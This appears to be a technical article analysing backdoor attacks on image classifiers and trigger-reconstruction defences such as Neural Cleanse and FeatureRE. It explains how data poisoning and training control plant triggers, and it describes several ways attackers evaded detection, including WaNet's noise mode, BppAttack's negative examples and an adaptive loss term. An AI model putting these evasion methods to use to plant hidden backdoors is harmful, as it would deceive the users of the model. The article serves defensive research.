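# Feature-space trigger reconstruction and unlearning in image classifiers

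## Backdoors triggered by image transformations, and why pixel-space reconstruction misses them

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, traffic signs or people's names. Today it is nearly always a deep neural network. A *backdoor*, which some papers call a "Trojan", is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture carries a particular change, the *trigger*, it returns a label that the attacker chose in advance, the *target label*. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first such networks in *BadNets*, starting with one that reads handwritten digits.

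Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, but an attacker has to put a backdoor into the network first and can then apply the trigger to any image. An adversarial example is a perturbation computed for one image to fool a network nobody has tampered with, and it usually does nothing to other images.

The earliest triggers were small patches. Defenders responded with *trigger reconstruction* (also called "inversion" or "reverse-engineering"), in which they search for a change to the image that acts as a suspect network's trigger. Attackers then moved to colour filters, slight warps and perturbations that differ for every image. Since 2022, several defences, including FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, have guided the search with the network's *hidden features*, which are the activations of an inner layer, usually the last convolutional one. The defender then repairs the network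 by disabling neurons or training it further. Whether this approach removes the newer backdoors better than a search over pixels depends first on which triggers a search over pixels can represent.

### How the backdoor gets in, and what the defender has

One way to plant a backdoor is *poisoning*, in which the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and lets the victim train the network as usual. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label while also learning its real task. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoning a tenth of the training images in the original digit experiment was enough for the trigger to work more than 99% of the time.

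The other route is the supply chain. Many users download a trained network or pay someone else to train one, and Gu and colleagues had this practice in mind. An attacker who controls the whole training run can alter the data, and can also rewrite the loss function or add training steps solely to hide the backdoor. Several of the attacks below depend on this control over training.

Defences are usually assumed to begin after training, with a defender who has the network, can compute gradients through it, and has a set of correctly labelled clean images. The defender does not know whether a backdoor exists, what the trigger looks like or which label it targets. These assumptions go back to *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the defence on which most later reconstruction methods build. The number of clean images varies considerably. *Neural Cleanse* used the training set itself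 for its search and reports similar results with test images, whereas *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FeatureRE, used ten clean images per class to repair networks. Discarding the suspect network is not always an option, since the user may depend on that particular pretrained model or lack the data to train another.

Two numbers describe the state of a backdoored network. *Benign accuracy* (BA) measures its ordinary work, and *attack success rate* (ASR) measures the backdoor:

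$$\text{BA}=\frac{\text{clean test images labelled correctly}}{\text{all clean test images}},\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered test images given the attacker's label}}{\text{all triggered test images}}$$

A successful attack produces a high ASR while keeping the BA close to that of an untouched network. Repairing the network should then lower the ASR without changing the BA. Both numbers are needed because a network that outputs random labels also has a low ASR.

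The attacker's label depends on the type of attack. In an *all-to-one* attack, every triggered image is assigned a single target label. In an *all-to-all* attack, images from each class are assigned the next class in the list, and those from the last class are assigned the first. The network must recognise the true class before it can shift it, so the ASR tends to stay near the BA. On CelebA, a face dataset on which a clean network reaches only about 79% accuracy, an all-to-all warping attack has an ASR of 78.58% and a BA of 78.73%. This ASR is close to the most such an attack could achieve, although it is well below the usual 99%.

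Attack success rate (ASR) can mean how often the *reconstructed* trigger fools the network or how often the *attacker's* trigger does. A defender in the field can measure only the first, and the two can differ widely. Wang and colleagues studied a face recogniser with a backdoor whose trigger the attacker had designed to excite chosen neurons. They switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to their reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

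### Eight triggers

A *patch* is the simplest trigger. The attacker of *BadNets* stamps the same few pixels at the same place on every image. Write $x$ for the clean image, $t$ for an image-sized *pattern* of colours, and $m$ for a *mask* with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image; where it is 0 the image stays. One fixed pair $(m,t)$ reproduces a patch exactly.

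*Blend* mixes a whole picture into the image instead of covering a corner. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a Hello Kitty drawing and an image of random noise. With the noise, 115 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 97%. The formula is the one above with the same small mask value at every pixel, so one fixed mask and pattern again reproduce the trigger exactly. But on a 32 by 32 image with a blend ratio of 0.2, the mask's entries add up to about 205, compared with 16 for a 4 by 4 patch.

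*SIG* adds a sinusoidal wave to the image, which appears as faint stripes. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) used a wave with a strength of 20 (on a scale of 255) and a frequency of 6 for traffic signs. They poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class, so every training label stayed correct. The wave is one fixed pixel pattern, but the mask formula can only approximate it because it moves each pixel towards a colour and cannot add a fixed amount. With a white pattern, a mask value of about 0.16 raises a mid-grey pixel by 20, but it raises a black pixel by 40 and does not change a white one.

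*Filter* attacks recolour every pixel with the kind of effect used on Instagram. Liu and colleagues introduced them in 2019 in their work on ABS, a defence that scans individual neurons. If a filter only fades the picture towards one tint, a fixed mask and pattern can copy it, with the mask covering the whole image, but most filters do more than that. A filter that raises contrast makes dark pixels darker and light pixels lighter, while the mask formula always brings them closer together because it takes a weighted average with a fixed colour. A filter that turns the picture grey mixes the three colour channels, which the formula treats separately.

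*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger. It draws random offsets for a coarse grid of control points (4 by 4 in the main experiments), scales them to a small strength, and interpolates them into a smooth displacement field. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from a slightly displaced spot in the original, using bilinear interpolation when that spot lies between pixels. The field is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image's content, so no fixed mask and pattern can express the trigger. People also have trouble seeing the warp. Forty trained participants misjudged 28% of a mixed set of clean and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for older triggers.

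*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator network $g$ alongside the classifier to compute a new pattern for each image. A diversity loss, $\|x-x'\|/\|g(x)-g(x')\|$, grows when two different images $x$ and $x'$ receive similar patterns. Without it, the generator converges to one universal pattern and the attack becomes an ordinary patch. About a tenth of the training examples carry a pattern made for a different image but keep their true label, so that the classifier learns to ignore borrowed patterns. With a borrowed pattern, the classifier still gave the right label to 88.16% of test images on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 96.80% on GTSRB (German traffic signs). A suitable mask and pattern therefore exist for any one image, but no single pair works for all of them.

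*ISSBA* also has a *sample-specific* trigger, one whose pixel pattern differs from image to image, but the attacker only needs to poison the training data. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) borrows its method from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder network writes a short string, such as the name of the target label, into the image as faint noise, and a decoder is trained with it to recover the string. The string stays the same but the noise varies with the image, so a fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce the trigger. Li and colleagues consider the Input-Aware attack's need to control the training loss a serious practical limitation. ISSBA succeeds more than 95% of the time with 2% of the training images poisoned.

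*BppAttack* reduces the colour depth of the image. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, round each colour value from 8 bits to 5 by default, which leaves 32 evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x)=\frac{\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{255}\cdot 31\right)}{31}\cdot 255$$

A value of 100 becomes 98.7 and a value of 104 becomes 106.9. These two almost identical greys move in opposite directions, which cannot happen when each is averaged with a fixed colour using fixed weights. Dithering then passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours to avoid visible bands, so the change at a pixel also depends on the pixels around it.

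### Two meanings of "feature-space trigger"

Papers on these attacks often refer to "feature-space" triggers but define the term differently. FeatureRE (Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls static perturbations of the input *input-space* triggers. It uses *feature-space* for any transformation of the input, whether a style change, a warp or the output of a generator network, so the term covers filters, WaNet, Input-Aware and ISSBA. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which shares many authors with FeatureRE, uses finer categories. It puts patches, Blend and SIG in "pixel space", filters in "signal space" and BppAttack in "numerical space", and reserves "feature space" for WaNet. The same filter is therefore a feature-space trigger in FeatureRE and a signal-space trigger in *UNICORN*.

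Both uses describe how the attacker makes the trigger, not how a defender looks for it. A defender can reconstruct a plain patch from hidden features, and can also search for a warp in pixel space, though that search fails. From here on, attacks go by their own names, and "reconstruction from hidden features" always refers to the defender's search.

### Neural Cleanse: search, outlier test, unlearning

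The reasoning behind Neural Cleanse is geometric. In a clean network, turning every image into, say, a stop sign takes a large change, because the images start far from that class. A backdoor is a shortcut: if a small patch sends everything to the stop-sign class, then the smallest change that does so is no larger than the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each label $y_t$ in turn as a possible target and solve

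$$\min_{m,\,t}\; L\big(M((1-m)\odot x+m\odot t),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for clean images } x .$$

$M$ is the suspect network, and its input is the image with the candidate trigger applied. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns the triggered image to $y_t$. The same $m$ and $t$ must work for all the clean images, whatever their true class. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures how much of the image the trigger covers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily coverage is penalized. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the final trigger sends more than 99% of clean images to $y_t$. Mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

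Every label, infected or not, yields some trigger this way, and the outlier test compares the sizes of these triggers. Suppose a five-class network gives mask sums of 12, 90, 100, 105 and 110. Their distances from the median, 100, are 88, 10, 0, 5 and 10. The median of these distances, the *median absolute deviation*, is 10. A label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times that deviation (the constant makes the scale comparable with a normal distribution). The label with sum 12 scores 88/14.826, or about 5.9. Neural Cleanse marks a label as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask sum is below the median.

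The test works only when most labels are clean, because otherwise the infected ones don't stand out. It also fails on an all-to-all attack, where the trigger sends different classes to different labels, so no pattern takes *every* image to $y_t$. The trigger must also be small. On GTSRB, with 32 by 32 pixel images, Wang and colleagues found that a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels put the infected label's mask size within the range of the clean ones. A 14 by 14 square has a mask sum of 196, slightly below that of the Blend trigger computed earlier. The comparison is rough because the search often finds a more compact trigger than the attacker's, but the test is likely to miss a trigger that covers the whole image, even when the formula can express it.

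The defender repairs the network by fine-tuning it on images that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their true labels, a procedure called *pixel-space unlearning* here. Wang and colleagues take a random 10% of the original training data, add the reconstructed trigger to 20% of that sample, leave all labels unchanged, and train for one epoch (a single pass through the sample). On GTSRB, the sample has about 3,500 images, about 700 of which carry the trigger. For PubFig, a small dataset of faces, they use the full training set instead of 10%. As a control, they run *plain fine-tuning*, which is the same training with only clean images.

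| Network | BA before | ASR before | BA after unlearning | ASR after unlearning | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), patch | 98.54% | 99.90% | 97.69% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB, patch | 96.51% | 97.40% | 92.91% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face, patch | 97.50% | 97.20% | 97.90% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig, patch | 95.69% | 97.03% | 97.38% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% | 99.90% | 79.20% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
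| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% | 97.60% | 78.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The ASR here is measured with the attacker's own trigger. Plain fine-tuning barely lowers it on the four patch backdoors, so the improvement there must come from the reconstructed trigger. The two "Trojan" networks are face recognisers with triggers designed to excite particular neurons, and fine-tuning them on clean images alone is nearly enough to remove the backdoor. Trojan Square is the network on which pruning failed. Its reconstructed trigger is in a different part of the image from the real one and has a mask sum of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, yet unlearning with it still reduces the real trigger's success rate to 3.70%. Unlearning can evidently work even when the reconstructed trigger does not closely resemble the real one, at least when both are patches that exploit the same backdoor.

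### A patch and a warp on a small grid

Take two grey images, three pixels high and four wide, with 0 for black and 8 for near-white. Image A has its edge between light and dark in the middle, image B one pixel further left. The patch sets the bottom-right pixel to 3. The warp fetches every pixel's value from half a pixel to the left, which amounts to averaging the pixel with its left-hand neighbour; the leftmost column stays as it is. (A real WaNet field varies over the image, but a constant shift is enough to make the point.)

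```
             Image A       Image B

original     0 0 8 8       0 8 8 8
             0 0 8 8       0 8 8 8
             0 0 8 8       0 8 8 8

patched      0 0 8 8       0 8 8 8
             0 0 8 8       0 8 8 8
             0 0 8 3       0 8 8 3

warped       0 0 4 8       0 4 8 8
             0 0 4 8       0 4 8 8
             0 0 4 8       0 4 8 8
```

For the patch, the mask is 1 in the bottom-right corner and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern is 3 in that corner. The formula gives the patched version of A, B and any other image, because where the mask is 1, the pattern's value replaces the original.

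In the third column, both images have the value 8 before the warp. Afterwards, A has 4 and B still has 8. A single pair $(m, t)$ would have to satisfy $(1-m)\cdot 8+m\,t=4$ for image A and $(1-m)\cdot 8+m\,t=8$ for image B. This is impossible because the same expression cannot equal both 4 and 8. The formula computes a pixel's new value only from its old value and position, but a warp also uses the values of neighbouring pixels.

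When the trigger is a warp, the search still returns the smallest patch-like pattern it can find that sends images to the target label. For a WaNet network trained on CIFAR-10 with the target label "airplane", Nguyen and Tran show that this pattern is a large, roughly airplane-shaped overlay, much like the one the search finds in a clean network. The outlier test therefore doesn't flag it. If a defender went on to the unlearning step anyway, the network would learn to ignore airplane-shaped overlays, but no image in the fine-tuning set would contain a warp.

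The search can still detect a trigger outside the formula if it finds some small fixed pattern to which the network responds, and a carelessly trained network may well have one. When Nguyen and Tran trained on warped images in the ordinary way, the network learned pixel-level traces of the warp. Neural Cleanse then found a pattern of a few scattered dots, far smaller than the one it finds for a clean network, and flagged the model. Nguyen and Tran escaped detection by adding a "noise mode", in which a fifth of the training images undergo a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their true labels, so that only the exact warping field activates the backdoor. BppAttack was also detected under standard training on CIFAR-10, where its anomaly index exceeded the threshold of 2. Wang and colleagues got below the threshold by generating adversarial examples that push images towards the target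 label and using them as negative examples, which taught the network to ignore every trigger for that label except the reduced colour depth. Both remedies require control of the training run, which an attacker who can only poison data lacks.

ISSBA does without that control, and how well its triggers transfer between images depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues tested whether noise computed for one image would activate the backdoor on another. It did so in 23.3% of cases on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and in 98.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. They suggest the second figure may be higher because faces resemble one another. So a network can learn to respond to something close to a shared pattern even when the trigger is designed to be specific to each image. Neural Cleanse still returned meaningless shapes for this attack, possibly because it penalizes mask area and the faint noise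 covers the whole image.

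## FeatureRE: reconstructing a trigger from hidden-layer features

Neural Cleanse fails on a warping trigger because it searches for one fixed change to the pixels, and a warp changes different pixels in different pictures. A backdoored network still gives all the warped pictures the same label, so their features must become similar at some layer, even if only the last. FeatureRE searches for the trigger in the hidden features, where that similarity should be easier to find.

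### The observation behind the method

In the paper that introduced FeatureRE, Wang and colleagues claim that triggered images share nearly the same values on a small group of hidden neurons, whatever else the images show. They reason that because a trigger makes the network assign the target label to any image, whether of a cat or a truck, the features for fur or wheels must have no effect on the label when the trigger is present. They call the backdoor's features and the benign features "orthogonal", meaning that changing one set does not affect the other.

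To test this, they trained backdoored copies of ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using six attacks: a BadNets patch, a filter, WaNet, Input-Aware, SIG and a clean-label attack, which alters training images with a generative network but leaves their labels correct. They plotted the features from the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. For two of the axes, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most, to clean training images. The vertical axis shows the norm (overall size) of the activations of the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor. They ranked the neurons using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input to a calculation contributes to its result. In all six plots, most triggered images form a flat sheet at about the same height, while the clean images do not.

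The plots are suggestive, but they don't fully test the claim. The vertical axis shows only the norm of hundreds of activations, and very different sets of activations can have the same norm. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5. Wang and colleagues also chose the neurons knowing the attacker's trigger, so we should expect these neurons to respond to it. The informative result is that the norm varies little between triggered images, but they show this only in the plots and don't measure the variation.

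### The backdoor hyperplane

FeatureRE cuts the suspect network $M$ in two. The first part, $A$, runs from the pixels to the last convolutional layer and turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $a=A(x)$. The second part, $B$, runs from the features to the output, so that $M(x)=B(A(x))$. A *feature mask* $m$ marks the neurons that belong to the backdoor, and a feature pattern $t$ holds the values they take when the trigger is present. The *backdoor hyperplane* is the set of all feature vectors with those values at the marked neurons:

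$$H=\{a : m\odot a=m\odot t\}$$

The unmarked neurons can take any value. (In geometry, a hyperplane has only one dimension fewer than the space around it. Fixing several neurons gives a smaller flat set, but the paper uses the word for this too.)

To put a clean image's features on the hyperplane, FeatureRE overwrites the marked entries and leaves the others alone:

$$a'=(1-m)\odot a+m\odot t$$

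This is Neural Cleanse's formula applied to features instead of pixels. It produces a *spliced* feature vector, taken partly from the clean image and partly from the trigger.

Take a toy network with four features and three classes, whose scores are

$$\text{cat}=2a_1,\qquad \text{dog}=2a_2,\qquad \text{target}=a_3+3a_4 .$$

The network picks the class with the highest score. The backdoor uses $a_4$, so the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the trigger sets $a_4$ to 4.

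| Feature vector | Cat | Dog | Target | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat image: (3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | cat |
| Cat image, spliced: (3, 0.5, 0.2, 4) | 6 | 1 | 12.2 | target |
| Dog image: (0.4, 2.8, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.9 | dog |
| Dog image, spliced: (0.4, 2.8, 0.3, 4) | 0.8 | 5.6 | 12.3 | target |

The cat score is still 6 after the splice because the evidence for a cat remains, but the target score is now twice as high.

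A universal trigger can work on any picture without producing the same activation values on each, because it only has to make the marked activations large enough. In the same example, the cat gets the target label once $a_4$ exceeds about 1.93, and the dog once it exceeds about 1.77. A trigger that raised $a_4$ to 3 for cats and to 7 for dogs would work on both, but the two would not lie on a common hyperplane. The claim that the marked activations are also nearly equal is empirical and rests on the six plots.

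### Tying the features to an image

Searching directly for values of $m$ and $t$ that make the spliced features of clean images receive the target label would succeed far too often, even on clean networks. An activation has no natural range, unlike a pixel, which must lie between 0 and 255. In a clean network where the target class depends on $a_3$ in the ordinary way, setting $a_3$ to 50 would give every image the target label, although perhaps no image can produce that value. The defender also can't easily tell which values are reasonable, because multiplying a neuron's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weight by ten changes the activation but not the network's predictions.

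FeatureRE gets around this by using only feature values that altered images produce. It trains a second network, $F$, that takes a clean image and returns an altered one, and sets $t$ to the average of the altered images' masked features. For a suspected target label $y_t$ and a small set of clean images $X$, the full problem is

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; L\big(B((1-m)\odot a+m\odot t),\,y_t\big),\qquad a\in A(X),\qquad t=\operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)$$

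$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(X)-X\|\le 0.15,\qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)\le 0.25,\qquad \|m\|\le 5\%\ \text{of the features.}$$

$L$ is again the cross-entropy loss.

$F$ is a UNet, a network that outputs an image of the same size as its input. It computes each output pixel from a neighbourhood of input pixels and all the colour channels, so it can represent changes that a pixel mask and pattern cannot. In the small grid from the previous section, it could turn the 8 in the third column of image A into a 4 and leave the 8 in image B unchanged, because the neighbouring pixels differ. It can also compute a different perturbation for every image, as the generator in the Input-Aware attack does. But a network this flexible can also fool a classifier in many ways unrelated to a backdoor, and the three bounds have to rule those out.

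### What each bound prevents

The bound on pixel change keeps the altered image close to the original by limiting the mean squared difference between them. This difference is computed on normalised images, in which each colour channel has a standard deviation of about 1. For CIFAR-10, a bound of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Without the bound, $F$ could turn every image of a cat or dog into a picture of the target class. A clean network would correctly give these pictures the target label, and their features would be similar, so the search could report a backdoor for any label of any network.

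The bound on spread ensures that the altered images have similar activations at the marked neurons. It is needed because $t$ is an average, which may not match the activation of any image. Suppose $F$ gives the toy network's cat an $a_4$ of 0 and its dog an $a_4$ of 8. The average is 4, and splicing in a 4 gives both images the target label. But the altered cat itself has a target score of only 0.2, and the network still labels it a cat. The standard deviation is 4, far above the limit of 0.25. If $F$ produced 3.9 and 4.1 instead, the average would still be 4, but the standard deviation would be 0.1, and both altered images would receive the target label. A weakness of the fixed limit is that it is in units of activation, which rescaling a neuron changes without changing the network's behaviour.

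The bound on mask size preserves most of the clean image's features. If the mask covered all of them, every spliced vector would be $t$, and the search would only have to push one average vector into the target class. In the toy network, the average of the cat and dog vectors is (1.7, 1.65, 0.25, 0.15), with a cat score of 3.4 and a dog score of 3.3. Raising its $a_4$ to 1.1 lifts the target score to 3.55, and both images would count as successes, although moving the cat's own vector into the target class takes an $a_4$ above 1.93. The spread bound partly guards against this, since cats and dogs also differ on the benign neurons. In a ResNet18 with 32 by 32 pixel images, the last convolutional layer has 8,192 activations, so a 5% limit allows about 410 in the mask.

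Wang and colleagues tightened and loosened each bound on 20 networks with an Input-Aware backdoor and 20 clean ones, but they did not remove any of the bounds.

| Bound | Tighter | Default | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel change | 0.05: 2 missed, 0 false alarms | 0.15: 1 missed, 1 false alarm | 0.35: 0 missed, 3 false alarms |
| Spread | 0.10: 3 missed, 1 false alarm | 0.25: 1 missed, 1 false alarm | 0.50: 1 missed, 2 false alarms |
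| Mask size | 3%: 3 missed, 0 false alarms | 5%: 1 missed, 1 false alarm | 10%: 1 missed, 2 false alarms |

As expected, tighter bounds usually miss more backdoors, and looser ones usually raise more false alarms. Each change affects one or two of the 20 networks, and overall accuracy never falls below 90%. The settings can therefore be somewhat off without greatly reducing accuracy, at least for this attack and dataset.

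### The search, step by step

The defender knows neither the target label nor the classes on which the trigger works. FeatureRE therefore goes through pairs of a source class and a target class, and for each pair repeats these steps up to 400 times:

1. Draw a batch of clean images from the source class.
2. Alter them with $F$, average their masked features to get $t$, splice $t$ into the clean images' features, and compute the loss for the target label.
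3. Add a penalty if the pixel change exceeds 0.15 and another if the spread exceeds 0.25. Then update $F$ by gradient descent while the mask stays fixed.
4. Compute the loss again, add a penalty if the mask exceeds 5% of the features, and update the mask while $F$ stays fixed.

The search updates $F$ and the mask in turn, holding one fixed while it changes the other. Updating $F$ moves it towards an image change that gives the marked neurons shared values and produces the target label. The mask then moves towards the neurons where those values most affect the label. The search treats the bounds as penalties and adjusts their weights as it runs, as Neural Cleanse does with $\lambda$.

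When the search for a pair ends, FeatureRE measures the share of spliced feature vectors that receive the target label. If the share is above 80%, it records the pair and marks the network as backdoored. Because this threshold applies to each pair separately, FeatureRE can look for all-to-all backdoors, unlike Neural Cleanse, which compares labels with each other and needs most of them to be clean.

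Testing pairs is slow because there are so many of them. Ten classes make 90 pairs, and the 43 classes of GTSRB make 1,806. To save time, FeatureRE uses K-Arm, a scheduler that keeps giving more optimisation steps to the labels that look most promising. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers the US research programme that funded FeatureRE, K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which run a full search for every label. Even with the scheduler, FeatureRE took an average of 531 seconds (about nine minutes) on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and 8,935 seconds (about two and a half hours) on one for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

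A clean network can also pass the 80% threshold, because it may have *universal adversarial perturbations*, small fixed changes that fool it on most images. FeatureRE uses a method from separate work by Liu and colleagues to tell these apart from planted backdoors. The detection results below come from the search and this check together, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the search would raise alone.

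### A success rate measured on spliced features

In both its loss and its final check, FeatureRE takes the clean image's features, overwrites the marked ones with $t$, and passes the mixture through $B$. It never runs the altered image $F(x)$ through the whole of $M$, so the 80% figure does not measure the share of altered images that fool the network.

The two measures can disagree even when $F$ satisfies all three bounds. Suppose $F$ changes the toy network's cat image so that $a_4$ rises to 4 and $a_1$ rises from 3 to 9. The altered image has a cat score of 18 and a target score of 12.2, so the network labels it a cat. The splice uses $a_1$ from the original image, so its cat score is 6 and it counts as a success. The spread bound does not prevent this, because $a_1$ lies outside the mask.

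So a success rate above 80% means that the network has a small group of neurons that can override the rest, and that slightly altered images can bring those neurons to roughly the required values. It does not establish that $F$ is a working trigger, which a defender could easily check by running the altered images through the network. Wang and colleagues compare reconstructed triggers with real ones for a filter, Blend and SIG, and the features look alike in their pictures, but they give no distance or success rate for the altered images. Whether $F$ works would matter a great deal to a defender who wanted to fine-tune the network on its output, but it matters less for FeatureRE's own repair, which uses only $m$ and reverses the sign of the masked activations.

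### Detection results

Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE. They compared it with four other reconstruction methods, giving the defender ten clean images per class. TABOR adds constraints to Neural Cleanse's search, and K-Arm is both a scheduler and a detector that searches for a small pixel trigger. DeepInspect trains a generator to produce candidate triggers, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to find those that push the output towards a single label. Half of the networks in each row of the table are clean, so a method that labels every network clean scores 50%.

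| Dataset and attack | Backdoored / clean networks | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 / 20 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 20 / 20 | 83% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 20 / 20 | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 20 / 20 | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 10 / 10 | 75% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
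| MNIST, WaNet | 10 / 10 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 75% | 90% |

FeatureRE has no advantage on patch triggers. It detected all 20 backdoored networks with one false alarm, while K-Arm detected all 20 with none. FeatureRE does better on newer triggers. It detected 18 of the 20 networks with a filter backdoor, while K-Arm detected none. For Input-Aware, FeatureRE detected 19 of 20, and no baseline detected more than 4. The gap is smaller for WaNet, where FeatureRE detected 18 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, ABS detected 11 and K-Arm detected 9. A search for a small fixed pattern can evidently find something in many warped networks, as Nguyen and Tran saw when they trained WaNet without its noise mode.

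The comparison omits Neural Cleanse but includes two close relatives, TABOR and K-Arm. The gap on filters and Input-Aware is wide enough that the small number of networks hardly matters. It does matter when comparing FeatureRE's own scores, since 93% on WaNet and 95% on Input-Aware differ by a single network out of 40.

Two further baselines, ULP and a meta-classifier, learn to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones using a collection of both, without reconstructing a trigger. On WaNet, ULP detected 1 of 20 backdoored networks, while FeatureRE detected 17 of the same 20. The meta-classifier reached 80% accuracy, compared with 95% for FeatureRE.

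The evidence for ISSBA, the sample-specific attack that needs only poisoned data, is much more limited. Wang and colleagues report 90% accuracy on the 200-class ImageNet subset, based on only ten networks. FeatureRE detected four of the five backdoored networks and raised no alarm on the five clean ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. FeatureRE can therefore detect an ISSBA backdoor in a network for large images, but five backdoored networks are too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

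For each of the remaining attacks on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE was tested on ten backdoored and ten clean networks. Its detection accuracy was 95% for SIG, 90% for an all-to-all patch and 85% for the clean-label attack. Results for all-to-all and clean-label backdoors were weaker on a larger network, Wide-ResNet34, trained on 224 by 224 pixel images from ten ImageNet classes. FeatureRE detected three of the five networks with each type of backdoor. For every other attack in that test, it detected at least four of five, again without false alarms.

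FeatureRE also needs enough clean data. Accuracy dropped considerably with fewer than ten clean images per class but hardly changed between ten and a hundred. With very few images, $F$ and $m$ can fit the peculiarities of those images instead of the backdoor.

### Which layer to use

The default cut between $A$ and $B$ comes after the last convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues tried earlier cuts as well, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

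| Cut after | Patch | Filter | WaNet | Input-Aware | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th layer | 88% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 86.5% |
| 11th layer | 93% | 85% | 88% | 85% | 87.75% |
| 13th layer | 98% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 89.5% |
| 15th layer | 98% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| Last layer | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% | 94.75% |

Patches are already easy to detect at the 13th layer, while detection of WaNet and Input-Aware improves only after that. This fits the idea that triggered images resemble each other more deeper in the network. A patch looks the same in every image, but a warp or a generated pattern must pass through more layers before the results look alike. However, the last two rows are nearly tied, and the filter score falls by about one network between them. Accuracy at the 9th layer is also well above the 50% that a method raising no alarms would score, so some of the separation is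 already present there.

Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They cite research showing that deeper layers of image classifiers separate concepts more, and infer that backdoor and benign features that are separate at one layer will stay separate at all later ones. This is plausible for a network that has learned to sort images by class, but it isn't guaranteed, because each convolutional layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, which can mix the features again.

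### Does every successful backdoor have this structure?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the layer results that any successful backdoor will produce the separation in the last convolutional layer. They argue that a backdoor without this separation would mix benign and trigger features, which would lower the benign accuracy or the attack success rate.

If this were true, an attacker could escape FeatureRE only by building a poor backdoor. The claim has little theoretical support. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* credits the FeatureRE paper with a proof that a trigger made of a mask and a pattern defines a hyperplane in the input space. The paper contains no such proof, and Wang and colleagues marked the questions about theoretical results in its submission checklist as not applicable. For a patch, the hyperplane result follows almost immediately, since all patched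 images have the same pixels where the patch is. It does not carry over to the hidden features or to a warp.

A more informative test in the FeatureRE paper used an adaptive attacker who knows how the method works and controls the training run. This attacker added a term to the training loss that discourages the network from separating trigger features from benign ones. The experiment used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with ordinary BadNets training for comparison.

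| Training | BA | ASR | FeatureRE's detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch backdoor | 94.34% | 99.98% | 98% |
| With the added loss term | 87.36% | 93.67% | 65% |

The 65% accuracy is reported without the number of networks tested. If half were clean, as in the other tests, and FeatureRE again wrongly flagged one in 20 clean networks as backdoored, it would have detected only about 7 in 20 backdoored networks.

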